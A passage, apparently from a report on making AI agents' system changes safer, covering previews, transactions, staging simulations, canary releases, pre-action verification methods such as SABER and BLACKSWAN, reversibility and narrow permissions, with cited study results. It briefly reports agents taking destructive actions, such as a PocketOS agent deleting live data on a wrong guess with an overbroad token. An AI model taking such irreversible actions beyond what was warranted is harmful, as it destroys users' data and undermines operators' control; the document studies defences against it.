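Tools that manage infrastructure, such as Terraform, can preview a change by listing everything they would create, modify or delete. In Grigorev's case, a preview of the destroy command would have listed the live course platform. But a preview shows only the tool's own targets, so it lists a database marked for deletion but not the programs that read from it. The preview will also be wrong if the state file is out of date.

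Database transactions let an engineer try a change to stored data and then cancel it. If the shop's agent converts old orders to cents inside a transaction and sees that it has changed two million rows instead of the 200 it expected, it can roll the change back before anyone is affected. Other programs normally can't see the new values until the transaction is final, so the trial doesn't show whether the refund job would reject them. To find out, someone would have to run the refund job's query inside the same transaction.

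A staging copy can show how several services behave together. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simplified copy on a demonstration social network with five kinds of fault. An older, GPT-4-level model proposed repairs, and the copy simulated each one by replaying the last five minutes of traffic data. The researchers estimated blast radius much like expected damage above, but weighted each service by its traffic.

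The model's repairs degraded 25.6% of previously healthy services when they ran immediately, and 5.2% when they were simulated first and a rule sent risky ones to a person. Simulating a repair took about eight seconds, but 35% of repairs needed human review. The copy also requires a complete dependency graph, so a service that depends on another through a hidden channel would look safe in the simulation. And if a staging environment shares storage with production, as may have happened at PocketOS, a trial can destroy live data.

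### Releasing a change gradually

In a canary release, engineers send a small share of real traffic to the new version and watch for trouble. This can expose hidden dependencies because real consumers use the new version, including those nobody has listed.

If a fault affects each request with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 requests and a 95% chance of appearing in the first 3,000. As a rule of thumb, a fault that affects a fraction p of requests has a 95% chance of appearing in the first 3/p requests or so.

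The overcharge affects every order in the shop, so anyone who checks the amount on the first order can see it. The refund failure takes longer to show up. If 2% of orders lead to a refund request, it takes about 150 orders to have a 95% chance of at least one request. A request may also come days after the order, so an hour-long trial could end before the refund job has processed any of the new orders.

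The formula also assumes that someone notices the failure. A monitor that counts only crashes would miss every rejected refund. If people notice a tenth of the failures, the release needs ten times as many requests. A fault that appears only under unusual load, like the older of the two Microsoft email bugs, may never show up in ordinary traffic.

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed company where engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Each change goes through automated tests, code review, a canary release and other checks, but a small fraction still cause severe incidents.

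### Checking before each change of state

Most of an agent's steps are reading, so safeguards can concentrate on the few that change something, such as deleting a file or issuing a refund. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that such changes made up 14% to 18% of steps in simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop.

They compared each run with a correct solution. The odds of success fell by 55% to 96% for every extra or missing step that changed state, depending on the model and the type of task. The odds fell by 1% to 19% for steps that only read information. Part of this gap comes from the grading, which checks whether the agent made the right changes to the database, so an agent that cancels one booking too many is almost certain to fail.

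Before a state-changing step, SABER reminds the agent of the relevant rules, describes the action in plain language, and asks the user to confirm it. It also removes old material from the conversation. The table gives success rates on a corrected version of the tasks.

| Model | Airline, without | Airline, with SABER | Shop, without | Shop, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
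| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

The weakest model gained the most. In a separate test of that model on the airline tasks, the reminder and the confirmation each added about 10 points alone and about 20 together. But another language model played the user. It had a clear goal and answered every question, while a busy person might approve everything.

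Asking the user to confirm an action also catches wrong targets better than it catches indirect dependencies. A user can spot that an agent is about to cancel the wrong flight, but one who has never heard of the refund job will confirm the switch to cents. On SWE-bench Verified, where only the reminders applied, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 42.6% to 45.1%, a gain small enough to be chance.

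Another approach is to have the agent look for reasons not to act. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo et al., 2026) describes BLACKSWAN, a system that does this before every state-changing action. The agent predicts what the action will achieve, writes down specific ways the action could be wrong, and then tests them without changing anything. If it confirms any of them, it has to propose a different action. For the switch to cents, the agent might suspect that another program reads the stored amounts, and a search for the orders table would confirm it.

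The researchers tested BLACKSWAN on AppWorld, a set of nine simulated everyday apps. On the harder tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 58.4% of the time without verification and 84.7% with BLACKSWAN. With ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence that an action is right, it succeeded 63.5% of the time in their reconstruction of the method and 69.8% according to ACCORD's developers.

Much of the benefit depended on writing the suspicions down before testing them. With the model's extended reasoning switched off, agents succeeded 81.6% of the time when they wrote their suspicions down first and 72.7% when they formed them while testing. For agents that looked for supporting evidence, the corresponding rates were 76.0% and 72.6%.

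The most common mistake with every method was leaving out a necessary change. Checks on proposed actions can't easily catch this, because an agent that overlooks the refund job never proposes to edit it. BLACKSWAN still reduced these omissions to 16.1 per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. It also checks the action that declares the task finished, and it rejected that action in 20.7% of failed tasks but only 2.9% of successful ones. An agent could also check at that point for consumers it hasn't considered. On three of the four models tested, however, the extra checking raised the cost by a factor of between 1.5 and 9.4.

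Simpler checks are fast but detect a narrower range of problems. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that checks whether a command is valid before it runs. The program typically took under three milliseconds and caught 95.8% of invalid commands, but wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. The paper also found that when a file had shifted by one line, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files, while edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced never did. These checks help an agent do what it intended, but they don't prevent a valid command from deleting the wrong database.

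### Reversibility and permissions

Forecasts and checks will miss some failures, so it also helps to limit the damage they do. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls a side effect reversible if the software running the agent can restore the previous state by itself from a recent snapshot. By that definition, a cancelled database transaction is reversible, but sending an email or deleting a file from storage that someone else controls is not.

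Being able to undo an edit quickly lowers D, the damage from a failure. Suppose the shop puts the switch to cents behind a setting that it can turn off within minutes, which cuts D from 0.25 to 0.10. The threshold for adapting a consumer then rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The setting also protects consumers that nobody listed, which adapting and checking don't do. But turning it off doesn't correct the orders already stored in cents or refund a customer who paid $2,500 for a shirt.

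Cai and colleagues combine reversibility and blast radius in one score:

confidence = 1 − (blast radius / largest blast radius among the proposed repairs) × (1 − reversibility)

Their system carries out a repair automatically if the repair's confidence score is at least 0.6. They rate the reversibility of restoring an old configuration at 0.9, so that repair always gets a confidence score of at least 0.9, however many services it might harm. They rate the reversibility of a restart at 0.1, but a restart still runs automatically if another proposed repair has a blast radius at least 2.25 times as large. A safer rule would set a fixed limit on damage instead of comparing repairs with one another.

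Few agent systems can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that undoing effects outside the agent's own system is rarer still. *Cordon* (2026) and *Atomix* (2026) avoid part of the problem by holding back actions such as emails until the rest of the task has passed its checks. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) argues for checking reversible actions as well, because the system may have no mechanism for reversing them.

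Narrow permissions limit damage without anyone having to predict it. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a separate program checks each state-changing request against a formal policy and the current system state, and blocks any the policy doesn't allow. At PocketOS, the agent's wrong guess would have been harmless if its token could only manage web addresses.

In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, when the model could choose only from five kinds of repair, with no simulation or human review, the share of healthy services it degraded fell from 25.6% to 14.2%. That was more than half of the full system's improvement.

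Restricting an agent's permissions offers less protection against damage from a change the user asked for. An agent needs permission to edit the pricing function to switch prices to cents, and that edit alone is enough to break the refund job.
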